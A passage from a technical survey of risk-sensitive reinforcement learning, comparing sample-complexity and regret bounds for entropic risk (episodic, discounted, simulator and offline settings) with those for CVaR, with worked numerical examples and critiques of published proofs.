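W_1 ≤ Σ_h E[exp(β(r_1 + ... + r_h)) · √(v_h/n_h)],

where n_h is the number of past visits to the state and action at step h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

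√Var(exp(βR)) · √(Σ_h E[1/n_h]).

The variance formula uses the same weights, exp(β(r_1 + ... + r_h)), that can make late errors look enormous. These weights and the variances together give the standard deviation of exp(βR), and dividing that by Z^π gives the ratio in the last column of the table.

How large can the ratio be? Write M = exp(|β|G_max), where G_max is the maximal achievable return. For β > 0, the variable exp(βR) lies between 1 and M. If its mean is μ, the Bhatia–Davis inequality limits its variance to (M − μ)(μ − 1). Dividing by μ² and maximising over μ gives

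Var(exp(βR))/μ² ≤ (M − 1)²/(4M),

with the maximum at μ = 2M/(M + 1). The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore at most

(M − 1)/(2√M) = sinh(|β|G_max/2).

For large |β|G_max, this limit is about exp(|β|G_max/2)/2, so its exponent is half that of the range. For negative β, exp(βR) lies between 1/M and 1. Multiplying it by M gives the previous range of 1 to M without changing the ratio, so the same limit applies.

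A variable reaches this maximum if it equals M with probability 1/(M + 1) and 1 otherwise. The two-action problem was also hardest at this reward probability, so the variance inequality holds with equality for the problem that gives the lower bound.

The squared ratio also equals the χ² divergence between the tilted distribution over episodes and the true one:

Var(exp(βR))/E[exp(βR)]² = χ²(Q*‖P) = Σ Q*(ω)²/P(ω) − 1.

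A learner with exponential utility must estimate averages under the tilted distribution Q*, but it collects its data under P. The χ² divergence measures the difference between the two distributions. For the policy that returns 0 with probability 1% and 10 otherwise, the divergence at β = −0.5 is 35, close to the maximum of 36.6 for returns between 0 and 10. When β is near 0, χ² is approximately β²Var(R), where Var(R) is the ordinary variance of the return.

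### The four bounds

The upper bound for identification holds with probability at least 1 − δ when ε is small. Up to constants and logarithms, Entropic-BPI stops after at most

((M − 1)²/M) · SAH/(exp(|β|ε) − 1)²

episodes. For β > 0 there is an extra factor of exp(2βε), which is close to 1. The lower bound, also for small ε and for δ < 1/16, states that some MDP requires an expected number of episodes of at least

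(1/1650) · ((M − 1)²/M) · (SAH/(exp(|β|ε) − 1)²) · log(1/δ),

with an extra factor of exp(−2|β|ε) for negative β. Since exp(|β|ε) − 1 is close to |β|ε, both bounds are of order exp(|β|G_max) · SAH/(β²ε²) when |β|G_max is large.

If the algorithm never stops, its regret over K episodes is at most of order

((M − 1)/(|β|√M)) · √(SAHK) + (exp(|β|H)/|β|) · S²AH,

again up to logarithms. For K ≥ 2M · SAH, the regret of any algorithm on some MDP is at least a constant times the first term.

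As β → 0, (M − 1)/|β| tends to G_max, so the identification bounds become G_max² · SAH/ε² and the leading regret term becomes G_max√(SAHK). When G_max = H, these are the risk-neutral rates SAH³/ε² and √(H³SAK).

The next table compares the leading terms as multiples of √K for |β| = 0.5, S = 10 and A = 4, with G_max = H and without constants or logarithms:

| H | RSVI2 (2021) | Hu and Leung (2023) | Entropic-BPI (2026) | Risk-neutral rate |
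|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,240 | 707 | 91 | 71 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 18,600 | 484 | 200 |
| 20 | 18 million | 5.6 million | 8,400 | 566 |

The new bound gives about 150 million episodes for identification at H = 10, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. Applying the crude conversion described above to Hu and Leung's regret bound gives 87 trillion.

Hu and Leung left open whether a regret bound finer than the worst case must depend on λ, the largest magnification at a single transition. The proof also bears on this question, because before its last inequality the leading term depends only on the ratio of standard deviation to mean for the policies played. In the earlier shop assistant example with ten independent customers, this ratio is at most 0.83, although sinh(2.5) is 6.05. The leading term is then 66√K, compared with 910√K from the bound with λ.

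### What G_max gains when rewards are sparse

Earlier bounds used H as a limit on the total reward. Suppose H = 20 but a task gives a reward on at most 4 steps. At |β| = 0.5, with ten states and four actions, the leading regret term falls from 8,400√K to 133√K, and the leading term for identification falls by a factor of about 4,000. If a task gives either a single reward of 1 or nothing, M is exp(|β|) and the leading term no longer depends exponentially on the horizon. This makes sense, because the best policy in such a task is the one most likely to get the reward, whatever β is.

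Entropic-BPI does not require G_max as an input, so its bonus allows for a reward on every remaining step, and the second term of the regret bound still contains exp(|β|H). In the sparse example, the second term is 350 million, and the leading term overtakes it only after about 7 trillion episodes, compared with 1.8 billion when every step can give a reward. The sparser the rewards, the more episodes it takes for the bound to reflect their sparsity. A designer who knew the maximum reward that could still follow from each state could build it into the bonus instead.

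### When does the match begin?

The claimed match applies to the leading √K term. With G_max = H, the second term is larger until K reaches about exp(|β|H) · S³AH. For β = 0.5 and H = 10, that threshold is about 370,000 episodes with five states and two actions, and about 6 million with ten states and four actions.

The proof supports a worse figure. It obtains a factor of H when bounding the range part of the certificate, then drops it in the next line. The factor returns as H² later in the identification proof, but the regret theorem omits it. With S²AH² in the second term, the two thresholds rise by a factor of 100, to 37 million and 600 million episodes.

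Some delay is unavoidable because the decisive outcome is rare. The lower bound starts only at 2M · SAH episodes, or about 120,000 in the larger example if G_max = H. Between that point and 600 million episodes, the upper and lower bounds have different orders of growth. The upper bound is still useful in part of this interval because, ignoring constants, it falls below the trivial bound KH after about 1.2 million episodes, compared with 35 million for RSVI2.

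However, the proof multiplies the leading term by 36e¹³, or about 16 million, mostly because it rounds (1 + 13/H)^H up to e¹³. The regret bound therefore falls below KH only after about 6 × 10¹⁷ episodes. The bounds match in how the difficulty grows with β, H, S and A, but they do not give a usable estimate of how many episodes to run.

A second problem is that the full bound does not reduce to the risk-neutral one as β → 0. Its leading term does, but the factor exp(|β|H)/|β| in the second term grows without limit. This looks fixable by changing the bonus. For β > 0, the bonus uses the largest possible exponentiated value, exp(β(H − h)), but the width of the range, exp(β(H − h)) − 1, would suffice because subtracting 1 from a variable does not change its variance or sampling error. The factor would then become (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|, which tends to H as β → 0.

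The identification bound has a similar second term, which is why it requires a small ε. The detailed theorem allows any ε up to 2/(|β|HS), which is 0.04 for |β| = 0.5, H = 10 and S = 10. That is about right when G_max = H and |β|H is not small. With sparse rewards, comparing the two terms in the proof shows that the leading one dominates only if ε is below about

exp(−|β|(H − G_max))/(|β|HS).

In the example with 4 rewards in 20 steps, this is 3 millionths of a reward, while the theorem's condition allows 0.02. The bound holds as an order of growth in every MDP only if the condition includes an extra restriction of this kind.

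### How complete are the lower bounds?

The lower bounds reuse the waiting-and-tree construction, with the success or failure probability set to about half of exp(−|β|G_max). Essakine and Vernade choose the advantage of the special combination of step, leaf and action so that any policy within ε of optimal must pick that combination in more than half of its episodes. Each visit to a combination provides evidence of order β²ε²M/(M − 1)², so the learner needs about (M − 1)²/(Mβ²ε²) · log(1/δ) visits to each of about SAH combinations, and the total number of visits is the identification bound.

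The regret bound follows by contradiction. If an algorithm had smaller regret on every problem in the family, picking one of its K policies at random would identify a good policy in K episodes, fewer than the identification bound requires. The argument is complete for both signs of β, with a constant of about 1/5,400.

The appendix contains a few small errors that do not change the orders of growth. One line uses the number of steps that give reward instead of the number on which the learner can wait, but both are at least H/3. Another drops a factor of 4, but the rounding to 1/1650 makes up for it. For negative β, the proof bounds a divergence using the variance of the wrong probability of the two. That inequality can fail for the largest ε the theorem permits, but a slightly stricter limit on ε fixes it.

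A more substantial qualification is that, for long horizons, Essakine and Vernade's lower bound is weaker than they describe. They give the leading factor as exp(|β|H/2)/|β| for worst-case problems where G_max is close to H. But in the family they construct, the learner can wait for a third of the episode and the tree can take up to another third, so G_max lies between H/3 and 2H/3. The exponent they prove is therefore at most |β|H/3, the same as in Xu, Gao and He's bound for negative β and smaller than the |β|H/2 of the two-action problem.

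For problems with G_max up to about H/3, the leading terms do match in every parameter, because removing some of the rewards from the construction produces any smaller G_max. For G_max near H, a small gap remains. The best compromise between steps that pay and combinations to search is to wait for about 1/|β| steps, which gives a lower bound of order

exp(|β|(H − d)/2) · √(SAK/|β|)/|β|,

where d is the number of steps spent in the tree. The upper bound is larger by a factor of about √(|β|H) · exp(|β|d/2). The first part of this factor is only 3.2 at |β| = 0.5 and H = 20, and d grows only logarithmically with the number of states. This is far smaller than the exponential gap that existed before 2026, but it is not a match up to constants.

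### The eight-state experiments

Essakine and Vernade tested the algorithm on a small MDP with two actions, safe and risky. The safe action moves one step along a chain of six states to a goal, which pays 1 on every remaining step. The risky action jumps from an early state to the fifth state of the chain, and from there it can dash to the goal. Both the jump and the dash can instead end in a bad state with no reward and no way out. The risk parameters are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.25 for jumps at the start, middle and end, and 0.85 for the final dash. With H = 7, the safe route earns a total reward of 1, at the last step, while a successful jump and dash earn 5.

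The identification experiments used ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, with the stopping time averaged over 15 runs. One series raised β from 2.5 to 4.5 with H fixed at 7, and the other raised H from 5 to 17 with β fixed at 0.5. In both, the logarithm of the stopping time rose roughly linearly, which is consistent with an exponential dependence on β and H.

However, these runs do not test the leading term of the theorem. With eight states, the theorem requires ε to be at most 0.1 in the easiest setting (β = 0.5, H = 5) and 0.008 in the hardest (β = 4.5, H = 7), so ε = 0.2 is too large in every setting. The range part of the bonus probably contributes to the growth with β too. In a fixed MDP with β > 0, the χ² divergence of a policy cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the probability of the policy's best outcome, so the leading term cannot keep growing exponentially once the policy stops changing, which happened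 at about β = 3.5. Essakine and Vernade noticed that the slope varied with β and suggested changes in χ² as the reason.

The regret experiments compared Entropic-BPI without its stopping rule against eight earlier algorithms: RSVI, RSQ, RSVI2, RSQ2, Hu and Leung's algorithm, and Liang and Luo's ROVI, RODI-OTP and RODI-PTO. They used β = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and ran for up to 10 million episodes. Entropic-BPI had the lowest cumulative regret at every β, and its advantage grew with β. This fits the smaller exponent, but the experiments used only one MDP, designed around a choice between safety and risk, and all of them used a risk-seeking learner.

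### Follow-up work

Two papers by Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, both from late 2026, describe the bounds as tight and build on them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* uses the same variance inequality for a learner with a simulator and discounted rewards. It compares the results only for small ε, where the second term does not matter. It also explains why the rest of the proof does not carry over. With a discount factor γ, the exponential Bellman equation raises the expectation to the power γ, so it is no longer linear in the transition probabilities, and there is no last step from which to work backwards. The sequel, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, studies learning from a fixed dataset.

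## What is known for discounted rewards, simulators and fixed datasets?

For the many tasks that have no last step, researchers usually use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound, called the effective horizon, plays the role of H. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The transition probabilities no longer depend on the step, so the learner has SA unknown distributions to estimate.

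A risk-neutral planner always has a stationary optimal policy, which takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. With exponential utility and discounting, such a policy may not exist, so researchers use two different objectives.

### The direct objective

The direct objective is the entropic value of the discounted return:

V(s; β) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ...))].

Multiplying future rewards by γ has the same effect on the learner's choices as multiplying β by γ, so the Bellman equation becomes

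V*(s; β) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βγV*(s'; γβ))] }.

The value at β depends on the values at γβ, which depend on those at γ²β, and so on. The learner becomes closer to risk-neutral with every step, and its best action in a given state can change.

Suppose β = −2 and γ = 0.9, and at every step the learner chooses between a sure 0.45 and an independent coin toss for 1 or 0. It evaluates a toss t steps from now with a risk parameter of −2 × 0.9^t. The toss is worth 0.28 when this parameter is −2, and more than 0.45 when it is above about −0.40. The best plan is therefore to take the sure reward up to step 15 and the toss from step 16 onwards. A learner that starts afresh at step 16 with β = −2 would take the sure reward instead.

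Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) prove in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* that every finite MDP has an optimal policy that becomes stationary after finitely many steps. The result dates from the 1970s, but they found parts of the original proof hard to verify and wrote a new one. The result holds because, for any γ, one stationary policy is optimal for all β in some interval ending at zero, and γ^tβ eventually enters that interval.

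The planner usually does not know when this happens, but it can approximate the optimal policy. Thoppe and colleagues describe methods from 2019 and 2023 that switch to a risk-neutral policy after k steps and work backwards from there. They object that this ignores the remaining risk sensitivity, but by Hoeffding's lemma the resulting loss is at most |β|γ^(2k)/(8(1 − γ)²). In the setting of the coin example, with returns of at most 10, k = 38 keeps the loss below 0.01.

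Cutting a discounted task off after H steps turns it into an episodic problem in which later rewards count for less. If the learner can restart the task, the bounds for episodic best-policy identification then apply, with a maximal return of at most 1/(1 − γ). Most work on discounted learning instead changes the objective.

### The recursive objective

The recursive objective applies the entropic measure afresh at each step, always with the same β:

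V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (γ/β) log E[exp(βV*(s'))] }.

The discount factor is now outside the logarithm. Applying the right-hand side to two value estimates multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. The equation therefore has a single solution, and a stationary policy attains it. In the coin example, the learner takes the sure 0.45 at every step.

The price is that the value no longer depends only on the distribution of the return. Suppose a coin toss pays 1 or 0 two steps from now, and the learner sees the result either one step or two steps from now. At β = −2 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

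| When the learner sees the result | Direct value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| After two steps | 0.256 | 0.229 |

The payment and its odds are the same in both cases, yet the recursive objective favours learning the outcome early. In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) treat the choice between the objectives as a modelling decision. The direct objective can let a learner enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays acceptable. The recursive objective discourages this at every step, which may be what a designer wants or may be too cautious.

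### Learning from a simulator

Mortensen and Talebi give the learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample transition from any chosen state and action, so the learner doesn't have to explore. Their algorithm, MB-RS-QVI, draws N samples for each of the SA state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and applies the recursive Bellman equation to the estimates until the values converge. Mortensen and Talebi count the total samples, T = NSA, needed to get every action value within ε of the truth (value learning) or to find a policy within ε of optimal from every state (policy learning).

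Write M = exp(|β|/(1 − γ)), the largest ratio between two exponentiated values. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound for value learning is

T = (SA/(ε²(1 − γ)²)) · ((M − 1)/|β|)².

One application of the Bellman equation adds an error of at most about (M − 1)/(|β|√N), which comes, as with RSVI's bonus, from the range of the exponentiated values and the steepest slope of the logarithm. Accumulating errors over later steps multiplies this bound by at most 1/(1 − γ), and solving for N squares every factor. The printed proof shows only that the estimates are not too low. Comparing the true and estimated Bellman equations at the true optimal values shows that they are not too high either.

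Policy learning needs up to min{S, 1/(1 − γ)²} times as many samples. Because the learned policy depends on the data, the proof must either cover all A^S stationary policies at once or allow for a policy loss of up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the value error.

For the lower bound, they use the rare-event argument again, with good and bad states that last forever. For small ε, any algorithm needs at least about

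T = (SA/(ε²β²)) · (M − 3)

samples in the worst case, for value learning and policy learning alike. The bound says nothing when |β| ≤ (1 − γ) log 3, because M is then at most 3. For larger |β|, the upper bound for value learning exceeds it by a factor of about M/(1 − γ)², or 15,000 at |β| = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

They also ran the algorithm on RiverSwim, a chain of eight states with a small reward at one end and a large, harder-to-reach reward at the other. With γ = 0.95, they compared a risk-neutral learner with risk-averse ones at β = −1 and β = −1.25 (+1 and +1.25 in their notation), averaging over 1,000 runs. At a given sample size, the error rose with risk aversion, noticeably even between β = −1 and β = −1.25. The largest datasets had 100 samples per state-action pair, while M is 485 million at |β| = 1, so RiverSwim is far easier than the worst case.

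### Removing the exponential gap

In October 2026 Bahrami and colleagues reanalysed the same algorithm and reduced (M − 1)² in the upper bound to (M − 1)²/M, which is close to M when M is large. They used Bernstein's inequality to bound the error using the variance of the exponentiated next-state value instead of its range. They then showed that the ratio of this value's standard deviation to its mean is at most (M − 1)/(2√M), as Essakine and Vernade did for episodic problems.

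The table shows the exponential part of each bound for |β| = 0.5, along with the polynomial factor by which the new upper bound for value learning still exceeds the lower bound:

| γ | Mortensen and Talebi, upper | Bahrami and colleagues, upper | Lower bound | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21,700 | 146 | 145 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 485 million | 22,000 | 22,000 | 400 |
| 0.975 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 485 million | 485 million | 1,600 |

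The new proof has a constant 16 times larger, so for small ε it gives a better guarantee only when |β|/(1 − γ) exceeds about 2.8. With ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9, |β| = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the number of samples guaranteed to be enough falls from 4.2 billion to 450 million.

The remaining gap of 1/(1 − γ)² probably arises because both bounds are loose. As β → 0, the upper bound becomes SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), while the known risk-neutral rate is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³). The proof of the upper bound assumes the largest possible error at every step, whereas the best risk-neutral proofs add up variances along a trajectory. Bahrami and colleagues remark in their November 2026 paper that changing the probabilities in the hard problem would improve the lower bound to SA/(ε²(1 − γ)²) in the same limit. Each bound would then differ from the risk-neutral rate by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) near β = 0. For policy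 learning, the extra min{S, 1/(1 − γ)²} also remains.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

The November paper studies the offline setting with the recursive objective. The learner must recommend a policy from N independent transitions, drawn from the states and actions that some earlier policy visited, without collecting more data. A hospital, for example, may have only records of past decisions and cannot try treatments at random to improve its estimates.

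Optimism is harmful here, because an offline learner that overrates a rarely tried action would recommend it and never learn of the mistake. The algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, is instead pessimistic. It estimates the transition probabilities and solves

V(s) = max{0, max over a of [ r(s, a) + (γ/β) log E[exp(βV(s'))] − b(s, a) ]},

where the expectation uses the estimated probabilities and b is a penalty that shrinks as the dataset contains more samples of the action. The penalty applies after the logarithm, so the learner subtracts it for either sign of β. For an action with n samples, it is about

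(4√2/|β|) · (√((M + 1/M − 2)ℓ/n) + (M − 1)ℓ/n),

where ℓ is a logarithmic factor, but never more than 1/(1 − γ). An action with no samples gets this maximum penalty and so never looks better than worthless. With high probability, the resulting V is a lower bound on what the recommended policy really achieves.

The penalty is severe. At |β| = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, with ten states, four actions, a million samples and δ = 0.05, an action needs about 11,000 samples before the algorithm treats it differently from one that never appears in the data, and about 530,000 before the penalty falls to 1.

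No algorithm can recover a good policy whose actions are missing from the data. The coverage condition compares d*(s, a), the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, with the share d^b(s, a) of that pair in the data:

C = max over s and a of min{d*(s, a), 1/S}/d^b(s, a).

C depends only on the optimal policy's actions, so the data may omit every bad action. The cap at 1/S prevents a single frequently visited state from inflating C. For example, suppose the optimal policy spends 55% of its time in one of ten states and 5% in each of the others. If its action in the first state makes up 10% of the whole dataset, and its action in each of the other states makes up 2.5%, then C is 2. Without the cap, C would be 5.5.

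For small ε, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of optimal, on average over the initial states, if the dataset has at least about

N = SC(M + 1/M − 2)/(d_min (1 − γ)²β²ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d_min is the smallest share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends in any state. The lower bound is

N = SC(M + 1/M − 2)/((1 − γ)β²ε²),

which has the same exponential factor and reduces to the risk-neutral rate as β → 0.

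Bahrami and colleagues describe the dependence on S as optimal, but the upper bound also depends on S through d_min. The shares add up to 1 over the S states, so 1/d_min is at least S, and the upper bound grows at least as fast as S². In the example above, d_min is 5%, and the two bounds differ by a factor of 200.

The bound is also infinite if the optimal policy never enters some state, yet a risk-averse policy should avoid dangerous states. The proof bounds the learner's loss by the largest penalty over all states, whereas a risk-neutral proof can average the penalties over the states that the optimal policy visits. The same argument would work if the maximum were taken over only the states that the optimal policy can reach. Avoided states would then no longer make the bound infinite, but a rarely visited state would still make it large. Removing d_min is an open problem.

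Earlier offline results assumed more about the data or used a different setting. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2024) uses the equivalence between risk aversion and planning against an altered model. Its algorithm handles large state spaces, but the guarantee covers only risk aversion and requires data on whatever any policy might encounter under a range of altered transition probabilities. In the November paper's restatement for the tabular case, the bound contains M² instead of M but has no d_min, so the newer bound is not smaller in every problem.

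*Pessimism Meets Risk* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives an offline guarantee for the direct objective in episodes of fixed length. It uses pessimism in linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. A sharper analysis in the paper reduces both the guarantee's dependence on d and its risk-sensitivity factor.

### Q-learning without a model

Thoppe and colleagues developed the first Q-learning-style algorithms for the recursive objective, which Evan Porteus introduced in 1975. The algorithms handle only risk aversion. Learning from samples is difficult because the expectation in the Bellman equation is inside a logarithm, so a single observed transition gives a biased estimate of the equation's right-hand side.

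One of their algorithms removes the logarithm. Let x(s, a) = exp((β/γ)Q(s, a)). The recursive Bellman equation then becomes

x(s, a) = exp((β/γ)r(s, a)) · E[(min over a' of x(s', a'))^γ].

The unknown probabilities now enter linearly because the power γ is inside the expectation. After each transition, the learner moves x(s, a) slightly towards exp((β/γ)r) times the observed value of the bracket, much as in Borkar's earlier Q-learning for the long-run average.

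The other algorithm keeps two tables, updated at different speeds. The fast table estimates the average inside the logarithm, and the slow table holds the action values, which move towards the logarithm of that estimate. Because the action values hardly change while the estimate catches up, the bias disappears in the limit.

Thoppe and colleagues prove that both algorithms converge to the correct values with probability one, even when the data come from a single long trajectory, provided that the learner keeps visiting every state-action pair and its step sizes shrink at suitable rates. The proof for the two-table method is fairly standard. It does not carry over to the one-table method, whose equation is a contraction on the logarithmic scale but whose update is additive on the original scale. For that method, they compare x with multiples of the true solution and show that the largest and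 smallest ratios of x to the solution both tend to 1.

For the two-table method with independently drawn state-action pairs, the expected error after n updates falls almost as fast as 1/√n. But the constant factor contains exp(3|β|/(γ(1 − γ))) when rewards are at most 1, which is about 17 million at |β| = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The one-table method has a similar proven rate only for a simplified version with a single number to learn.

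### How close is the recursive solution to the direct one?

Thoppe and colleagues use Jensen's inequality and the concavity of x^γ in x to prove that, for any stationary policy and any negative β, the recursive value is at most the direct value. Their algorithms therefore find the stationary policy with the highest such lower bound on the direct value, but another policy may have a higher direct value.

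In their counterexample, the learner returns to a decision state every second step. Action a pays nothing at once and then 4 or 0 with equal odds. Action b pays 0.5 at once and then 4 with probability one quarter, otherwise 0. At β = −1 and γ = 0.9, always choosing the same action gives these values from the decision state:

| Objective | Always a | Always b |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 3.2 | 4.0 |
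| Direct | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Risk-neutral | 9.5 | 7.4 |

The recursive objective scores every future gamble as if its stakes were undiscounted, so it ranks the steadier action b higher. Under the direct objective, distant gambles are small and the higher mean of a matters more. Thoppe and colleagues prove that the recursive objective ranks b higher at every γ, and that the loss under the direct objective from following the recursive one grows without limit as γ → 1.

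The recursive objective can also produce a more cautious policy than the direct one. In another example from the same paper, a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 at every later step, while a safe action gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and β = −0.1, the recursive solution always chooses the safe action. The optimal policy for the direct objective chooses the safe action for 37 steps and the risky one at every step after that, because by then the loss, discounted to the start, is too small to matter.

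In tasks that are certain to end under every stationary policy, the optimal values of the two objectives converge as γ approaches 1, if rewards are never negative. The best achievable values of E[exp(βR)] and its recursive counterpart differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected number of steps before the task ends. This bound is on the exponential scale, so it can be weak in units of reward. For example, with K = 10, γ = 0.99 and β = −0.5, the bound is 0.1. A direct value of 10 corresponds to an exponentiated value of only 0.0067, so the recursive value could be as much as 5.5 lower.

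## Is the exponential cost a reason to choose another risk measure?

The exponential factor exp(|β|H/2) in the entropic regret bound is not by itself a reason to choose another risk measure. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction τ of outcomes, has regret that grows only like 1/√τ, but the two rates can't be compared directly because τ and β measure caution on different scales. At the same degree of caution, the entropic bound is a million times larger than the CVaR bound on some return distributions and smaller on others. CVaR also needs a larger state space for planning.

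### CVaR and its extra state variable

For a tail level τ between 0 and 1, the definition is

CVaR_τ(R) = max over b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ },

where (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best b is the τ-quantile of the return. At τ = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as τ → 0 it approaches the worst possible return. For the policy that returns 10 except for a 1% chance of 0, the worst 5% of episodes include every failure, so CVaR at τ = 5% is 8.

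CVaR's tail level has the same meaning in every task, and doubling all the rewards doubles CVaR. In *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) object that the entropic value lacks this scaling property and that β is hard to interpret. In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) call the entropic family narrow and little used in practice.

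However, a planner cannot optimise CVaR on the original states alone. Wang, Liang and colleagues give a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. At the second, the learner chooses between a risky action, which gives 1.5 with probability 75% and otherwise 0, and a safe action, which always gives 0.5. At τ = 25%, always choosing the risky action and always choosing the safe one both give a CVaR of 0.5. Choosing the risky action only after a first reward of 0 raises the CVaR to 0.75. Under the entropic measure, a policy can ignore the first reward and still be optimal.

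The usual remedy, adding the collected reward to the state, here takes the form of a "budget": the learner starts with a target b and subtracts each reward as it arrives. For each starting budget, the planner minimises the expected shortfall E[(b − R)⁺] by working backwards:

V_h(s, b) = min over a of E[V_{h+1}(s', b − r)], with V_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺.

It then picks the starting budget that maximises b − V_1(s, b)/τ. In the example, the best budget is 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the remaining budget is 0.5, which the safe action covers exactly. After a first reward of 0, the budget is still 1.5, and the risky action has an expected shortfall of 0.375, compared with 1 for the safe action.

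### Regret bounds for CVaR

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bound for CVaR, as part of a class of objectives that average the quantiles of the return with chosen weights. If L limits how much weight any range of quantiles can have relative to its width, the regret is at most of order

L · √(H³S³AK),

up to logarithms. For CVaR, L = 1/τ. The bound excludes single quantiles such as the median, because all their weight falls on one point. It also assumes that the largest conceivable return, H, can occur with some probability, which a designer can arrange with a very unlikely extra path, and that the learner can compute the best policy for any known MDP.

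Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, adapted UCBVI to the states with budgets. They scale returns to [0, 1], assume known reward distributions, and use the same transition probabilities at every step. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, has regret of order √(SAK)/τ in general, and of order √(SAK/τ) if every policy's return has a density bounded away from zero. That condition fails whenever rewards are fixed numbers, as in the tabular problems of the entropic literature, because the return then has only finitely many values.

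In *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, Chen (2026) removed the condition without changing the algorithm. A budget of 0 always gives an objective of 0, so the learner only picks a budget whose estimated shortfall is at most τ. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most its mean, which is at most τ plus an estimation error. This bound on the variance changes 1/τ to 1/√τ in the leading term of the regret bound.

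The other terms still contain 1/τ. With ten states, four actions, H = 10 and τ = 5%, the leading term dominates only after about 6.4 billion episodes, ignoring logarithms. With the published constants and δ = 0.05, the whole bound falls below the trivial bound K after about 8 trillion episodes. Like the entropic bounds, it describes how difficulty grows but can't be used to decide how long to train.

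The lower bound of Wang, Kallus and Sun is also of order √(SAK/τ). Its proof uses actions that fail with probability about τ, at the leaves of a tree with roughly A^(H−1) states. The printed condition on K is too weak for very small τ, because the argument needs K to be at least of order A/τ. With two actions and τ = 10⁻⁷, their bandit theorem would give a regret of about 1,620 after 1,118 episodes, which is impossible because each episode can add at most 1.

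The budget increases computation but adds nothing to what the learner must explore, since its changes are known. The planner must cover a grid of budgets with spacing η, so one planning pass takes about S²AH/η² operations, compared with S²AH for the entropic measure. Rounding rewards to the grid also adds at most KHη/τ to the regret. Wang, Kallus and Sun recommend η = 1/√K and call the extra regret lower-order, but at that spacing it can reach H√K/τ. In the example above, this is 200√K, compared with 28√K for the leading term. A spacing of 1/K reduces the extra regret to at most H/τ in total, but with 10,000 episodes, each planning pass then takes 10,000 times as many operations as it does at 1/√K.

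Applying CVaR at every step would avoid both the budget and the exponential factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, by Deng, Khan and Zou, proves an upper bound of order SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) samples for discounted tasks with a simulator. But this objective is no longer the CVaR of the total reward.

### How large should β be?

β is measured in units of one over reward, so a designer who multiplies all rewards by 100 must divide β by 100 to keep the same preferences. The number to choose is therefore |β| times the range of the return, or |β|H if that range is H. The third column of the table gives the leading term of the Entropic-BPI regret bound as a multiple of its risk-neutral value, without constants. The last column shows how a risk-averse learner values an even chance of H or nothing.

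| \|β\|H | exp(\|β\|H/2) | Multiple of the risk-neutral rate | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.01 | 0.44H |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.04 | 0.38H |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.28H |
| 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.14H |
| 10 | 148 | 15 | 0.07H |
| 20 | 22,000 | 1,100 | 0.03H |
| 40 | 485 million | 12 million | 0.02H |

Risk sensitivity increases regret only modestly up to |β|H = 5. At 5, the regret multiple of 2.4 means the learner needs about six times as many episodes for the same average shortfall, and it already values the gamble at just over a quarter of its mean. Raising |β|H from 5 to 20 multiplies the regret by more than 450 but lowers the gamble's value only from 0.14H to 0.03H.

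Holding |β|H fixed is not always right for long tasks. If the H rewards are independent, the variance of the return is at most H/4. With |β| = 1/H, the entropic value is at most about an eighth of the maximum one-step reward below the mean, however long the task, while the standard deviation can grow like √H. For the gap between the mean and the entropic value to grow in proportion to the standard deviation, |β| must shrink like 1/√H instead of 1/H. With |β| = 1/√H, the worst-case factor is exp(√H/2), which is 148 at H = 100.

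Numerical problems can also limit the choice of risk measure. In *RAPTOR* (2021), a paper on planning by gradient descent, instability restricted the exact entropic measure to β = −10⁻³ in two tasks and −10⁻⁴ in a third. Its experiments with stronger risk aversion used the mean-variance approximation instead.

### Matching a tail level to β

An exponential in |β|H and a power of 1/τ are more similar than they look. The hard problems for both measures contain a rare failure, which has probability τ for CVaR and about exp(−|β|H) for the entropic measure. Setting τ = exp(−|β|H) turns 1/√τ into exp(|β|H/2). Both measures lead to high regret on these problems because a rare event has a large effect on the objective.

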